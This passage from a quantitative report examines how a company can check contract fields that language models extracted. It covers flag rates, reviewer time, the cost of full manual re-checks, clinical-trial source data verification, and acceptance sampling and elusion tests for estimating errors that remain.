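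The floor depends mainly on the checking model and how the company compares answers. In a second extraction, a false alarm occurs when the first model was right and the second returned something else. The second model may have made a mistake, written the right answer differently or interpreted an unclear definition another way. In Khan and colleagues' test, the second model was wrong on about 12% of the fields, so a better one should raise fewer false alarms.

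Yi (2026), in *Double Triangle Annotation*, argues that a two-model design will need less human work as models improve, because the models will agree more often. This is a fair objection to the bottom rows of the table, which keep f at 6% while the first model improves. A company that upgrades both models should need less human work than those rows suggest, but one that upgrades only the first will have the same minimum human workload.

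Better models won't remove false alarms that come from wording, such as the different names for one brain region in Young and colleagues' trials.

### Fewer false alarms or more errors caught

The next table keeps the error rate at 2% and changes the other two rates. The last row uses the approximate rates from Sanlier and colleagues' four-model comparison, and the other rows use rates invented for illustration.

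| Checking method | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Flags | Share real | Errors accepted unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 6% | 7,080 | 17% | 800 |
| Half the false-alarm rate | 60% | 3% | 4,140 | 29% | 800 |
| A sixth of the false-alarm rate | 60% | 1% | 2,180 | 55% | 800 |
| A more sensitive check | 80% | 12% | 13,360 | 12% | 400 |
| Four models, flagging any disagreement | 87% | 48% | 48,780 | 4% | 260 |

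Halving the false-alarm rate saves 2,940 checks, more than five times as many as halving the error rate. But it leaves the same 800 errors in the data, so a company that wants less work and better data has to lower both rates.

The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to find out what causes them. For *EviStreams* (2026), an expert in systematic reviews checked a model-assisted classification of every mismatch between the models' answers and the reference standard in 52 studies. Only 30% were model errors. Most of the others came from mistakes in the reference, differing conventions, ambiguous fields or the scoring method. These were mismatches with human answers, and many of the studies came from the lowest-scoring parts of the material, so the 30% won't carry over to contracts. A company could still classify its first few hundred flags the same way.

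Clearer field definitions often reduce extraction errors. In *EviStreams*, removing the hints, rules and examples from the definitions on one oral-cancer form cut Claude's F1 score from 0.724 to 0.247. The effect was usually much smaller, so the work should start with the fields that cause the most flags.

Catching more errors normally means checking more flagged fields. The more sensitive check in the table adds 6,280 flags and finds 400 more errors, or about 16 checks per extra error, compared with 6 at the starting point. Checking accepted fields at random would take about 116 checks per error, since the 92,920 fields accepted at the starting point contain 800 errors. The four-model comparison flags nearly half the fields and takes about 77 checks per extra error relative to the starting point, which is only a modest improvement on random checking.

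In *EviSearch*, a real example of this trade-off, the review queue held 15.6% of the cells in a table of clinical-trial data. The queue contained 40% of the errors, and 27% of the queued cells were wrong, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 13%. The share of errors caught and the false-alarm rate are both worse than those assumed for the contracts. One reason may be that all its agents ran on the same model. Another may be that the system had already reconciled their answers, which probably removed some of the easier errors before anyone counted them.

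Correcting the errors in the queued cells raised accuracy from 91.70% to 95.22%. Also reviewing every cell that both extraction agents had left empty raised it to 98.04%, but people then had to review 63.4% of the table. These extra cells made up 47.8% of the table and added 2.8 percentage points of accuracy. Reviewing the same number of unqueued cells at random would have added about 2.7 points, so the wider rule was barely better than random selection. The system's developers reported all these gains, which assume that the reviewer corrects every error.

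### A better first model makes errors that are harder to catch

The first table also uses a 60% catch rate for every error rate, which is probably too optimistic. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to questions in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. One checking model, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions from the small Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors. When a strong model went wrong early, the rest of its solution tended to follow logically from the mistake.

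Suppose the catch rate dropped in the same way for the contracts, from 68% to 17%, when the company replaced a first model that is wrong on 5% of fields with one that is wrong on 1%. The number of errors accepted unseen would fall from 1,600 to 830, but it would have fallen to 320 if the catch rate had stayed at 68%. With false alarms still at 6%, the second model would flag 6,110 fields, and only 170 of them would contain real errors.

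A drop that steep is unlikely for contracts. Zhou and colleagues' checkers had to follow a long argument with no source to compare it with, while a contract field is a short value that a model can look up. In a second extraction, the checking model never sees the first answer, so a plausible one can't mislead it. But more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, which also lowers the catch rate. Newer checkers show the same pattern on maths. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro identified errors by Claude Sonnet 4 more easily than errors by stronger models.

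Zhou and colleagues found that checkers had a higher false-alarm rate on hard problems. The checkers often rejected a right answer because it differed from their own wrong solution. This kind of mistake appeared in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. A checking model that works out a complicated renewal date incorrectly could reject the correct date in the same way.

### Separate sums for different types of field

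All three rates vary with the type of field, so a single calculation for the whole table can be misleading. The model in *Who Fails Where?* was much less accurate on fields that needed interpretation than on dates and numbers. *AI-driven evidence synthesis* describes a test in which an older Claude model got 98 of 1,873 items wrong, and 79 of those errors concerned numbers of participants.

Suppose 15 of the 20 contract fields are plain facts and 5 need interpretation. The rates below are invented, but they give the same 2% error rate overall, and the checking model catches 60% of the errors in each type of field.

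| Type of field | Fields | Error rate | False-alarm rate | Flags | Errors accepted unseen | Accepted fields that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | 75,000 | 0.5% | 2% | 1,720 | 150 | 1 in 490 |
| Interpretation needed | 25,000 | 6.5% | 18% | 5,180 | 650 | 1 in 30 |

The total number of flags is close to the 7,080 in the first table, but three-quarters of them now fall on a quarter of the fields. Even after checking, an accepted liability clause is about 16 times as likely to be wrong as an accepted start date. The company might reasonably leave the plain facts alone and work on better definitions for the other five fields.

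### From flags to hours

The time a flag takes depends on whether the reviewer does a quick check against the quotation or reads the whole contract file. One full reading can settle every flag in a contract, so its cost depends on the number of contracts with at least one flag:

hours = (quick checks × minutes per check + contracts read × minutes per contract) ÷ 60

If flags fall at random, the share of contracts with at least one flag is 1 − (1 − flag rate)^20, where the flag rate is the number of flags divided by the number of fields. The table assumes that a quick check takes 1.5 minutes and a full reading takes 15. It compares using only quick checks with using only full readings.

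| Error rate | Flags | Hours if every flag gets a quick check | Contracts with a flag | Hours if people read all of those contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16,800 | 420 | 4,870 | 1,220 |
| 5% | 8,700 | 220 | 4,190 | 1,050 |
| 2% | 7,080 | 180 | 3,850 | 960 |
| 1% | 6,540 | 160 | 3,710 | 930 |
| 0.1% | 6,054 | 150 | 3,570 | 890 |

Even at an error rate of 0.1%, people would have to open 71% of the contracts, nearly always because of a false alarm. They would open fewer if the flags clustered in a few bad scans.

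Most companies would mix quick checks and full readings. If every flag gets a quick check and one in five then needs a full reading, the total for the 2% row is about 490 hours. Quick checks take less time partly because the reviewer sees less of the document, so they can miss something like the amendment to the catering contract.

The 1.5 minutes is a rough figure from two studies of other kinds of work. In *HIRA* (2026), which describes a system for sorting documents into categories, one reviewer made 1,945 corrections in about six working days, or roughly one every 1.5 minutes, assuming eight-hour days. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), two researchers working on medical papers took 83.3 seconds per extraction task when they had a model's answers to check, and 113.9 seconds without them.

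Legal questions may take longer. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) reports that one reviewer spent 8.25 hours on 99 answers to legal questions and another spent 7.55 hours, or about five minutes an answer. At that speed, the 7,080 flags would take 590 hours instead of about 180.

### How much time checking saves in practice

Several studies have timed people checking a model's data extraction instead of extracting the data themselves. The people checked all of the model's work, so the results help to estimate the time per check but can't show how much time people would save by checking only flagged items.

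In the largest comparison, *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) tested the two methods within six real systematic reviews. Having Claude extract the data and a person verify it saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The studies had an average of about 148 data items each, so the saving was very roughly 17 seconds per item, though Gartlehner and colleagues say that tracking time consistently was difficult. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality and RTI International, a research institute with staff on the project, funded the work.

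In a smaller randomised trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, the average time was 27.5 minutes with a model's help and 34.5 minutes without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues reported a larger saving of 27%, but it comes from only two people, who timed themselves while testing the research team's model.

Checking also takes longer when the first extraction is poor. *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials* describes a test of a tool that predates today's language models. Reviewers took a median of 8.0 minutes to verify a colleague's extraction of a trial, but 13.8 minutes to review and correct the tool's. Extracting the data by hand took 16.4 minutes. A better first model may therefore save time on each check even when the number of flags hardly changes.

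### How many flags real systems produce

Published flag volumes vary about fourfold. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) gives a typical upper limit on flag volume for a system that flags its low- and medium-confidence answers. *SAGE* (2026) reports the same result as Dalmia and colleagues' trial on company guidelines and appears to describe the same system.

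| Source | Material | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *HIRA* | 30,233 documents to classify | 6.4% |
| *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* | 15,998 fields from education studies | 9.5% (sent to a third model) |
| *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* | Clinical-trial data | Typically 10% at most |
| Yi | 13,595 fields from old French medical directories | Under 15% |
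| *EviSearch* | Clinical-trial data, 133 fields per publication | 15.6% |
| Marques and colleagues | Claims for home improvements, 200 test samples | About 24% |
| *SAGE* | 3,896 rules from company guidelines | 28.6% |

All of these figures come from the people who built or ran the systems, most of whom have an interest in showing that little human work remains. The 7% assumed for the contracts is near the bottom of the range. At *EviSearch*'s rate, the company would have 15,600 flags.

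A small review queue can also mean that a system misses a lot. *HIRA* sent few documents to people, but its final F1 score was only about 0.85. The share of incoming documents it sent to people fell from about 18.8% to 6.2% as it stored reviewers' corrections and used them as examples. A company's first few hundred contracts are therefore likely to need more checking than later ones.

The choice of models also affects the queue. On one page of 380 fields, Yi's reviewers changed 18.4% of the fields when the pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL, and 26.3% when it was Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.

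Cutting the number of checks doesn't cut reviewers' time by the same proportion. Marques and colleagues' system in Portugal raised productivity by 20%. If skipped checks took no time and everything else took as long as before, field checks would have made up only about a quarter of the reviewers' work. Reviewers also had to handle about 10% of documents by hand because the system couldn't read their formats. Experienced reviewers often put their own savings at up to 40%, twice the measured gain, so a company should time its reviewers on a sample of flags instead of asking them how much time they save.

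## When does checking everything by hand stop being worthwhile?

If a person needs 40 seconds to compare a field with its contract, checking all 100,000 supplier-contract fields by hand takes about 1,100 hours and costs about $67,000 at $60 an hour. That money is wasted if the first model is so inaccurate that people could have extracted the data themselves in the same time, or so accurate that the reviewers find almost no errors.

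### When the first model is wrong too often

Let r be the time a person needs to extract a field from scratch (earlier, r stood for a correlation), v the time to check a field and k the time to repair a wrong one. Checking every field and repairing the wrong ones takes an average of v + pk per field. The model therefore saves no time once

p > (r − v) ÷ k

If a reviewer needs 90 seconds to extract a value by hand, 40 to check the model's answer and 100 to repair a wrong one, checking every answer saves time only when the model's error rate is below 50%. A repair can take longer than a fresh extraction because the reviewer first has to rule out the model's answer.

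The error rate at which checking by hand stops saving time falls quickly as checks get slower. If a check takes 70 seconds, it saves no time at an error rate of 20%. Checking an empty field may never save time, because confirming that a contract has no liability cap means reading the whole contract, just as extracting the information by hand would.

Models rarely get half of all fields wrong, but they can get half of the values wrong in the hardest ones. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, a model's average accuracy was 73%. The model gave incorrect values for 25% of the cost data on average, and for 56% in the worst paper. *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence for Data Extraction in Systematic Literature Reviews*, by Mishra, Vats and Wang, reports accuracies of only 37.0% to 66.7% on some regulatory and clinical-trial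 tasks. A company with a few fields like these could have people extract them by hand and use the model for the rest.

Below the limit, even a poor first model can save time. Wang and colleagues gave two researchers a model that was right on about 66% of study characteristics and 57% of trial results in a sample that annotators checked. The researchers still worked 27% faster with it, and their accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. They saved the most time on trial results, which are usually deep in a paper, because the model's answer helped them find the right passage. They saved the least on study characteristics, which are often in the abstract. A model would likewise save little time on finding a contract's end date if it is on the first page.

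*Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner 2025) fits this pattern. It compared data extraction with and without Claude's help within six systematic reviews, and the median time per study was 84 minutes with Claude and 125 minutes for people alone. But one of the six reviews, on nerve blocks for pain after heart and chest surgery, seems to have taken longer with Claude (85 minutes against 60). People working alone on that review needed only about 16 seconds per data item, the shortest time of the six, so Claude had little time to save.

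A faster model would save little time, because human review takes up most of it. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, extraction with human review took just under 14 minutes per study, 22 minutes less than extraction by hand. The model took only 26.6 seconds of those 14 minutes. Elicit, which sells software for literature reviews, says its tool shortens the reviewer's work by linking each value to its source.

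### When errors are too rare to be worth finding

At the other end, the question is whether a check prevents more loss than it costs. Let d be the chance that a reviewer notices an error and L the average loss from leaving a wrong field in the data. A check is worth making only if its cost is below

p × d × L

A 40-second check costs about 67 cents. If reviewers notice 80% of errors, checking everything by hand is worthwhile only when the loss from an uncaught error (L) is more than about $17 at a 5% error rate, $42 at 2% and $833 at 0.1%.

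L is an average over all wrong fields, and most of them do no harm. A wrong notice period costs nothing if the company never tries to end the contract. Suppose one wrong notice period in 50 leads to a loss of $10,000 and the others cause none. L is then $200, and at an error rate of 2%, each check costs 67 cents and prevents an average loss of $3.20. If a wrong postal address costs the company $5 in returned letters, checking an address prevents an average loss of only 8 cents at the same error rate.

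The company should therefore do this calculation for each of the 20 fields. Checking one field in all 5,000 contracts costs about $3,300, so it could check every notice period and leave the addresses unchecked. Li and colleagues recommend a similar approach for medical reviews, with three levels of automation depending on how complex and risky the data are.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Reviewers probably notice fewer than the assumed 80% of errors. In the studies of human extraction that Gartlehner collected, error rates ranged from 34% to 36% when one person worked alone, and from 16% to 24% when a second person verified the work. If these studies are comparable, the second person removed only about 30% to 55% of the errors. If d is 40% instead of 80%, every break-even loss given above doubles.

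Gartlehner and colleagues provide the best direct test of people checking a model's work. In their six reviews, covering 63 studies and 9,341 data items, Claude replaced the first of two people.

| | Claude, verified by a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Incorrect | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
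| Wrong calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Invented data | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The verified data were at least as good as the data from people alone and took less time to produce. But 9% of the items were still wrong after a person had checked every one, so a company that pays for a full manual re-check shouldn't assume the result is free of errors.

The two-point difference in accuracy is less certain than it would be with 9,341 independent items, because the items came from only 63 studies and errors within a study tend to occur together. The difference in major errors is small enough to be due to chance. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, the preprint of the same study, concluded that a model can improve accuracy, but the journal version says only that the method may be a viable and more efficient alternative.

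Both error rates may also be underestimates. According to Gartlehner's slides, the adjudicators went back to the original papers when the two methods gave different answers, so a mistake that both methods made would probably not have been counted.

The study used Claude 2.1, 3.0 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, all of which are now old. A newer first model should make fewer errors, but the reviewer won't necessarily find a larger share of them.

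There is little newer evidence. Mishra and colleagues searched three databases in May 2026 for comparisons published since January 2025 and found only seven that qualified, apparently including Gartlehner and colleagues' own. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), posted in June, is a plan to repeat the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 trials of children's medicine and contains no results. One team will have two people extract and verify the data, and the other will have a person verify Claude's extractions. The adjudicator will again look only at items on which the teams disagree, so this study won't count errors shared by both teams either.

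### Why people miss rare errors

People are worse at spotting things they seldom find, which is part of why checking everything by hand can stop being worthwhile when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a target in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. A likely explanation is that people who rarely find anything give up each search sooner.

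The effect may be weaker when a reviewer checks contract fields, because each check has a definite question to answer. But if d fell in the same proportion, from 80% to about 60%, the break-even loss at an error rate of 0.1% would rise from $833 to about $1,110. The value of a check would then fall faster than the error rate.

The low-prevalence effect is also a reason to prefer flags to a full re-check. At an error rate of 2%, a reviewer who checks everything finds at most one error in every 50 fields. With the catch rate and false-alarm rate assumed in the previous section, about one flag in six marks a real error, so a reviewer who checks only flagged fields should find it easier to stay alert.

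Automation bias is a separate problem. It could make reviewers accept wrong answers even if errors were common, as long as those answers looked as convincing as the catering contract's 30 days.

One of Gartlehner and colleagues' results may be a sign of this. Invented data were the only type of error in the table that was more common with Claude than without it, even though a person had checked Claude's answers against the papers. But the difference is only 0.3 percentage points, and the study wasn't designed to find its cause.

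The order of work may matter too. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies in which health workers used AI. People working with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone less often than expected. They did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one passed finished work to the other. In a full manual re-check, the AI normally passes finished work to a person. However, in a randomised trial by Guido and colleagues, which the same paper cites, people working with AI were as accurate as people reading patients' charts by hand, and much faster.

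The company could protect an important field against automation bias by hiding the model's answer until the reviewer has written down their own. The reviewer would then be extracting the field from scratch, which takes 90 seconds instead of 40 and costs $1.50. This is affordable for notice periods at an L of $200, but doing it for all 20 fields would use up the time the first model saved.

### Corrections that add errors

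Reviewers also change some right answers to wrong ones. A reviewer might change a correct notice period of 60 days to 30 after finding the contract's main text but overlooking the amendment. After comparing their tables, Zhu and colleagues' students likewise assigned more of the correct numbers to the wrong patient group.

Let h be the share of correct fields that a reviewer changes by mistake. In a table of N fields, a full re-check removes Npd errors and adds N(1 − p)h new ones. It adds more than it removes when

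p < h ÷ (d + h)

If reviewers notice 80% of errors and wrongly change 0.5% of correct fields, checking everything by hand adds more errors than it removes once the extraction error rate falls below about 0.6%. The 0.5% is an assumption, and a company would have to measure its own rate.

At the contracts' error rate of 2%, a full re-check would remove 1,600 errors and add 490, which leaves 890 in the data. The next table shows how large the average loss per wrong field must be before the re-check pays for itself. It assumes that a false correction does as much harm as an original error.

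| Error rate | Reviewers notice 80%, no false corrections | Reviewers notice 80%, 0.5% false corrections | Reviewers notice 40%, 0.5% false corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $17 | $19 | $44 |
| 2% | $42 | $60 | $215 |
| 1% | $83 | $219 | Never pays |
| 0.1% | $833 | Never pays | Never pays |

False corrections make little difference when errors are common. At an error rate of 1%, they more than double the break-even loss, and at 0.1% the company would be paying for checks that make its data worse.

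Reviewers' mistakes also reduce the advantage of a full re-check over checking only the flagged fields. With a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 6%, reviewers check 7,080 flagged fields. If they notice 80% of the errors and wrongly change 0.5% of the correct fields, about 1,070 errors remain. Checking the other 92,920 fields would reduce that to about 890, which takes about 520 extra checks, or $345, for each additional error removed.

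If reviewers notice only 40% of errors, checking the unflagged fields adds more errors than it removes. Reviewers would correct 320 of the 800 errors in those fields but introduce about 460 new ones.

The company can reduce this harm with little extra work by having a second person confirm every change before it goes into the table. If reviewers notice 80% of errors, the full re-check would produce about 2,090 changes, which would take about 23 hours to confirm at 40 seconds each. If the second person rejects four in five of the false corrections and none of the real ones, the re-check adds 98 errors instead of 490. The error rate below which it does more harm than good then falls from 0.6% to about 0.12%. The second person should see the contract and both values without being told which one is the correction, or they may approve whatever the first reviewer did.

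### How clinical trials moved away from checking everything

Clinical trials have long relied on re-checking all their data by hand. In source data verification, monitors visit hospitals and compare the values in a trial's database with the patients' records. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that this verification can account for up to 30% of a trial's costs. Many trials now verify only the data that matter most, an approach called risk-based monitoring.

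Abbasi and colleagues measured what verification adds in their trial, I-SPY COVID, which tested treatments on 1,111 patients with severe COVID-19. Monitors couldn't visit hospitals during the pandemic, so the trial relied on a short daily checklist, central review of the data and, at some sites, automatic transfer of laboratory results. After the treatment arms had closed, a US government funder asked for verification, and monitors checked 340,532 fields from 333 patients.

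They found errors in 1,234 fields, or 0.36%. The corrections changed the recorded day of recovery for nine patients, by a median of two days. The corrections also added a heart attack and a case of gastrointestinal bleeding that were missing from the trial's database. The trial's doctors linked neither event to a study drug. None of the corrections changed the trial's conclusions about any treatment.

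The work took about 61,000 hours and cost $6.1 million, or $18 per field and $4,862 per error found. The cost per error found is also the break-even loss, because the 0.36% includes only errors the monitors noticed and so already accounts for d. Verification would have paid for itself only if the average error of this kind did at least about $4,900 of harm.

A contract check should cost far less. The $6.1 million included travel, meetings, training and answering queries, and is equivalent to about six hours per form. *Evaluation of source data verification in a multicentre cancer trial (PROTECT)* (Lane, Davis and colleagues, 2013) reports that checking in a British prostate cancer trial took an average of 51 minutes per participant for about four forms, or 13 minutes a form. If checking cost 67 cents a field and found errors in 0.36% of fields, it would break even when each missed error caused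 an average loss of about $184.

Abbasi and colleagues were judging the methods of their own trial. The sample wasn't random, because the sites and monitors chose which patients to verify. The 0.36% is also a minimum, because nobody knows how many errors the monitors overlooked. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, a literature review, found no absolute measure of how accurate verification is. It warns against cutting verification without knowing how many critical errors would go undetected.

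*Effectiveness of remote risk-based monitoring and potential benefits* reports a much higher yield in another trial, where 2.1% of the critical data contained errors that only source data verification could have detected. These were about 40% of all errors in the critical data. A company that took 0.36% as typical could badly underestimate how many errors it would miss without source data verification.

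In I-SPY COVID, the share of wrong fields ranged from zero to 1.2% across sites, and it was three times as high on the health history form as on the daily form. During verification, the trial's routine reviews and the sites themselves led to 16 changes in the data behind the main results, while verification itself led to nine. At sites that adopted automatic transfer, the error rate fell from 0.37% to 0.29%. For the contracts, this would mean checking the templates and fields with the highest error rates first, and copying values from existing systems wherever those systems are reliable.

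The finding that the conclusions didn't change is harder to apply to contracts, because an error in a notice date isn't averaged out the way small errors are in a trial or meta-analysis.

### When a full re-check still makes sense

A very large loss can justify checking every value of a field even when errors are rare. If a wrong liability cap costs $10,000 on average and reviewers never make false corrections, a 40-second check pays at any error rate above about 0.01%. But if reviewers wrongly change 0.5% of correct fields, a plain re-check adds more errors than it removes at any error rate below 0.6%, however large the loss from each error. When stakes are high and errors are rare, the data needs a more careful check, in which reviewers don't see the extracted answer and any change they make is confirmed.

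A law or contract may also require a company to check, whether or not checking is worthwhile. The I-SPY COVID team designed its trial to run without source data verification but had to do it anyway because a funder required it. The company can then choose only how to check, which the requirement may leave open.

In small collections, checking everything by hand is often the cheapest option. Checking 50 contracts with 20 fields each would take about 11 hours and cost about $670. Setting up a second model, writing rules for comparing answers and measuring the catch rate would probably cost more. At a 2% error rate, the 1,000 fields would also contain only 20 errors for measuring the catch rate. *Mapping Randomized Controlled Trials of Family- and Community-Centered Healthcare Interventions* used a GPT-5 model to extract data from 76 publications, and two people checked the output in turn. They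 made minor amendments for 43 of the publications, mainly to make descriptions consistent and to calculate figures that the papers hadn't reported.

Full checking is also reasonable while a company has no reliable estimate of the error rate. If reviewers notice 80% of errors and make no false corrections, the break-even loss is about $8 at an error rate of 10% and $833 at 0.1%, so a guess at the error rate is a poor basis for deciding whether checking is worth the money. For 5,000 contracts, though, checking a random sample first to estimate the rate is much cheaper than checking them all. If the contracts arrive in batches from newly acquired businesses that use different templates, an estimate from the last batch may not hold for the next. The company could then check every contract from each business until it has an estimate for that business.

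## How can the remaining errors be measured without checking everything?

At the rates assumed so far, people have checked the 7,080 fields that the checking model flagged, and nobody has looked at the other 92,920. About 800 of those accepted fields are wrong, but the company can't tell that from the flags. The simplest way to estimate the number is to check a random sample of the accepted fields.

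The sample has to be random, because the fields that a reviewer happens to open or a supplier complains about aren't typical. To avoid automation bias, people should extract each sampled value from the full contract file without seeing the models' answer. Extracting 300 fields at 90 seconds each takes seven and a half hours.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose people check 300 accepted fields and find no errors. If a share e of all accepted fields is wrong, the chance that n sampled fields are all right is (1 − e)^n. The highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

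(1 − e)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When e is small, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so

e ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who reported no complications from a procedure and might wrongly conclude that it was safe.

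If a sample of 300 fields contains no errors, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 1%. That still allows up to about 930 errors in the 92,920 accepted fields. If the accepted fields contained 800 errors, a sample of 300 would contain none of them about 7% of the time.

The upper limit on the error rate depends on how many fields people check and hardly at all on the size of the table, so checking 300 fields and finding no errors gives about the same limit for 5 million fields as for 90,000. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 fields with no errors, or 75 hours of work. Errors in the sample raise the limit, to about 1.6% for one error in 300 fields and 2.6% for three.

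If the company expects to find errors, it can choose the sample size from the margin of error it wants:

n = 1.96² × e(1 − e) ÷ margin²

*MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) used this formula to plan a check of data that Gemini models had extracted from hospital discharge summaries. For an expected accuracy of 80% and a margin of error of six percentage points, the formula gave a sample of 171 cases per section of the summaries. Three doctors then compared the extractions with the source text and found accuracies of 92.2% to 99.8%. A six-point margin would be too wide to be useful for accepted contract fields, where the expected error rate is under 1%. Measuring that rate to within 0.3 points requires checking about 3,600 fields.

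Checking one field in each of 300 contracts measures the error rate more precisely than checking all 20 fields in 15 contracts, though it takes longer. Errors cluster within contracts, so checking all 20 fields from one bad scan reveals little more than checking a few of them. If errors in the same contract have a correlation of 0.1, the 300 fields from 15 contracts provide only as much information as about 100 independent fields (300 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.1)).

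### Sampling by field type and by stakes

In the earlier split of the contract table, about 150 errors remained among 73,280 accepted plain facts, and 650 among 19,820 accepted fields that need interpretation. A simple random sample of 300 would include only about 64 of those fields that need interpretation. Even if all 64 were right, the error rate for such fields could be as high as 4.7%, which would mean 930 errors among them.

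The company would do better to sample 300 of each type. Suppose people find 1 error among the plain facts and 10 among the interpretive fields. Each result has to be scaled up separately:

- Plain facts: 73,280 × 1 ÷ 300 = about 244 errors
- Interpretive fields: 19,820 × 10 ÷ 300 = about 661 errors

The estimated total is about 905 errors, or 1.0% of accepted fields. Dividing the 11 errors found by the 600 fields sampled would give 1.8%, which is too high because half the sample came from the fields that are most often wrong.

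How heavily to sample each field also depends on what its errors cost. A 1% error rate in one field means 50 wrong values across the 5,000 contracts. At the average losses assumed earlier, 50 wrong notice periods would cost $10,000, while 50 wrong postal addresses would cost $250. Showing that a field's error rate is below 1% requires checking 300 values and finding no errors, so doing this for all 20 fields would take 6,000 checks, nearly as many as the flags required. It makes more sense to sample notice periods and liability caps heavily and put the low-stakes fields together in one small sample.

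### A rule for passing or reworking the data

After estimating the remaining errors, the company still has to decide whether to use the data. Manufacturers make that kind of decision with *acceptance sampling*, in which an inspector checks a fixed number of items from a batch and passes the batch if few enough are defective.

The buyer sets two error rates, one that is good enough and one that is too high. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, gives the usual risks as a 5% chance of rejecting a batch at the good rate and a 10% chance of accepting one at the bad rate. If the buyer sets the rates at 0.5% and 2%, it can stay within both risks by checking 500 accepted fields and passing the batch if no more than five are wrong. The table compares this plan with one that checks 300 fields and allows no errors.

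| True error rate in accepted fields | Chance of passing: 500 fields, up to 5 errors | Chance of passing: 300 fields, no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Almost 100% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 96% | 22% |
| 0.86% (the running example) | 74% | 7% |
| 1% | 62% | 5% |
| 2% | 7% | 0.2% |

If the company required a sample with no errors, it would reject data with an error rate of only 0.5% nearly four times out of five. The larger sample lets the company tolerate a few errors and still reject bad data.

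If the data fail, the company can rewrite the field definitions and extract again, or have people check every field of the type that failed. Correcting only the errors in the sample would leave nearly all the errors in place. Drawing another sample from the same data wouldn't solve the problem either, because data with a 2% error rate would have about an 18% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

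ASTM, a standards body, covers the switch from checking everything to checking samples in its standard E1994. ASTM advises analysing past inspection results first, because sampling saves money only if most batches are good enough to pass. A company that expects most of its batches of contracts to fail should improve the extraction before designing a sampling plan.

A failed sample can also show what to fix. *Three layers and two revelations* describes an audit of 904 breast-screening visits whose details a rule-based program had extracted from patient records. The audit found seven errors. In four of them, a doctor had recalled a woman even though her mammogram was coded as normal. A new rule for that pattern found 82 more cases in the full data.

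The paper reports that this cut the error rate from 0.77% to 0.33%, but the second figure is the other three errors divided by the same 904 visits. With three errors in a sample of that size, the true rate could be as high as about 0.9%. A company that fixes a pattern of errors it found in one sample should measure the new error rate on a new sample.

### The elusion test in litigation

Lawyers in the United States have a similar problem, because each side in a lawsuit may have to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones. Software ranks the documents, people review those near the top, and nobody reads the rest. In an *elusion test*, people read a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones the search missed. *Review validation statistics*, a help page from Relativity, which sells such software, calls the result the "error rate of the discard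 pile".

Courts and opposing lawyers usually care more about recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from an association of specialists in electronic evidence, works through an invented example with 5 million documents:

| | Marked relevant by reviewers | Marked not relevant by reviewers | Never reviewed |
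|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant documents in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents in the whole group | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

The elusion test uses only the last column. Of the 2,000 sampled documents, 2% were relevant, which implies 80,000 relevant documents in the whole pile. If the reviewers made no mistakes, recall is 250,000 ÷ (250,000 + 80,000), or 76%. But the samples from the other two groups show that the reviewers made many mistakes, so recall is really 225,000 ÷ (225,000 + 300,000 + 80,000), or 37%.

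These numbers are deliberately extreme, and the article's author advises plaintiffs' lawyers, who benefit from stricter tests. But the article also cites a real case from the law firm Redgrave. In that case, an elusion test estimated recall at 100%, while an expert's blind review of a random sample from the whole collection estimated it at 64%. The elusion test found no relevant documents among those the search software had discarded, but human reviewers had marked relevant documents as irrelevant.

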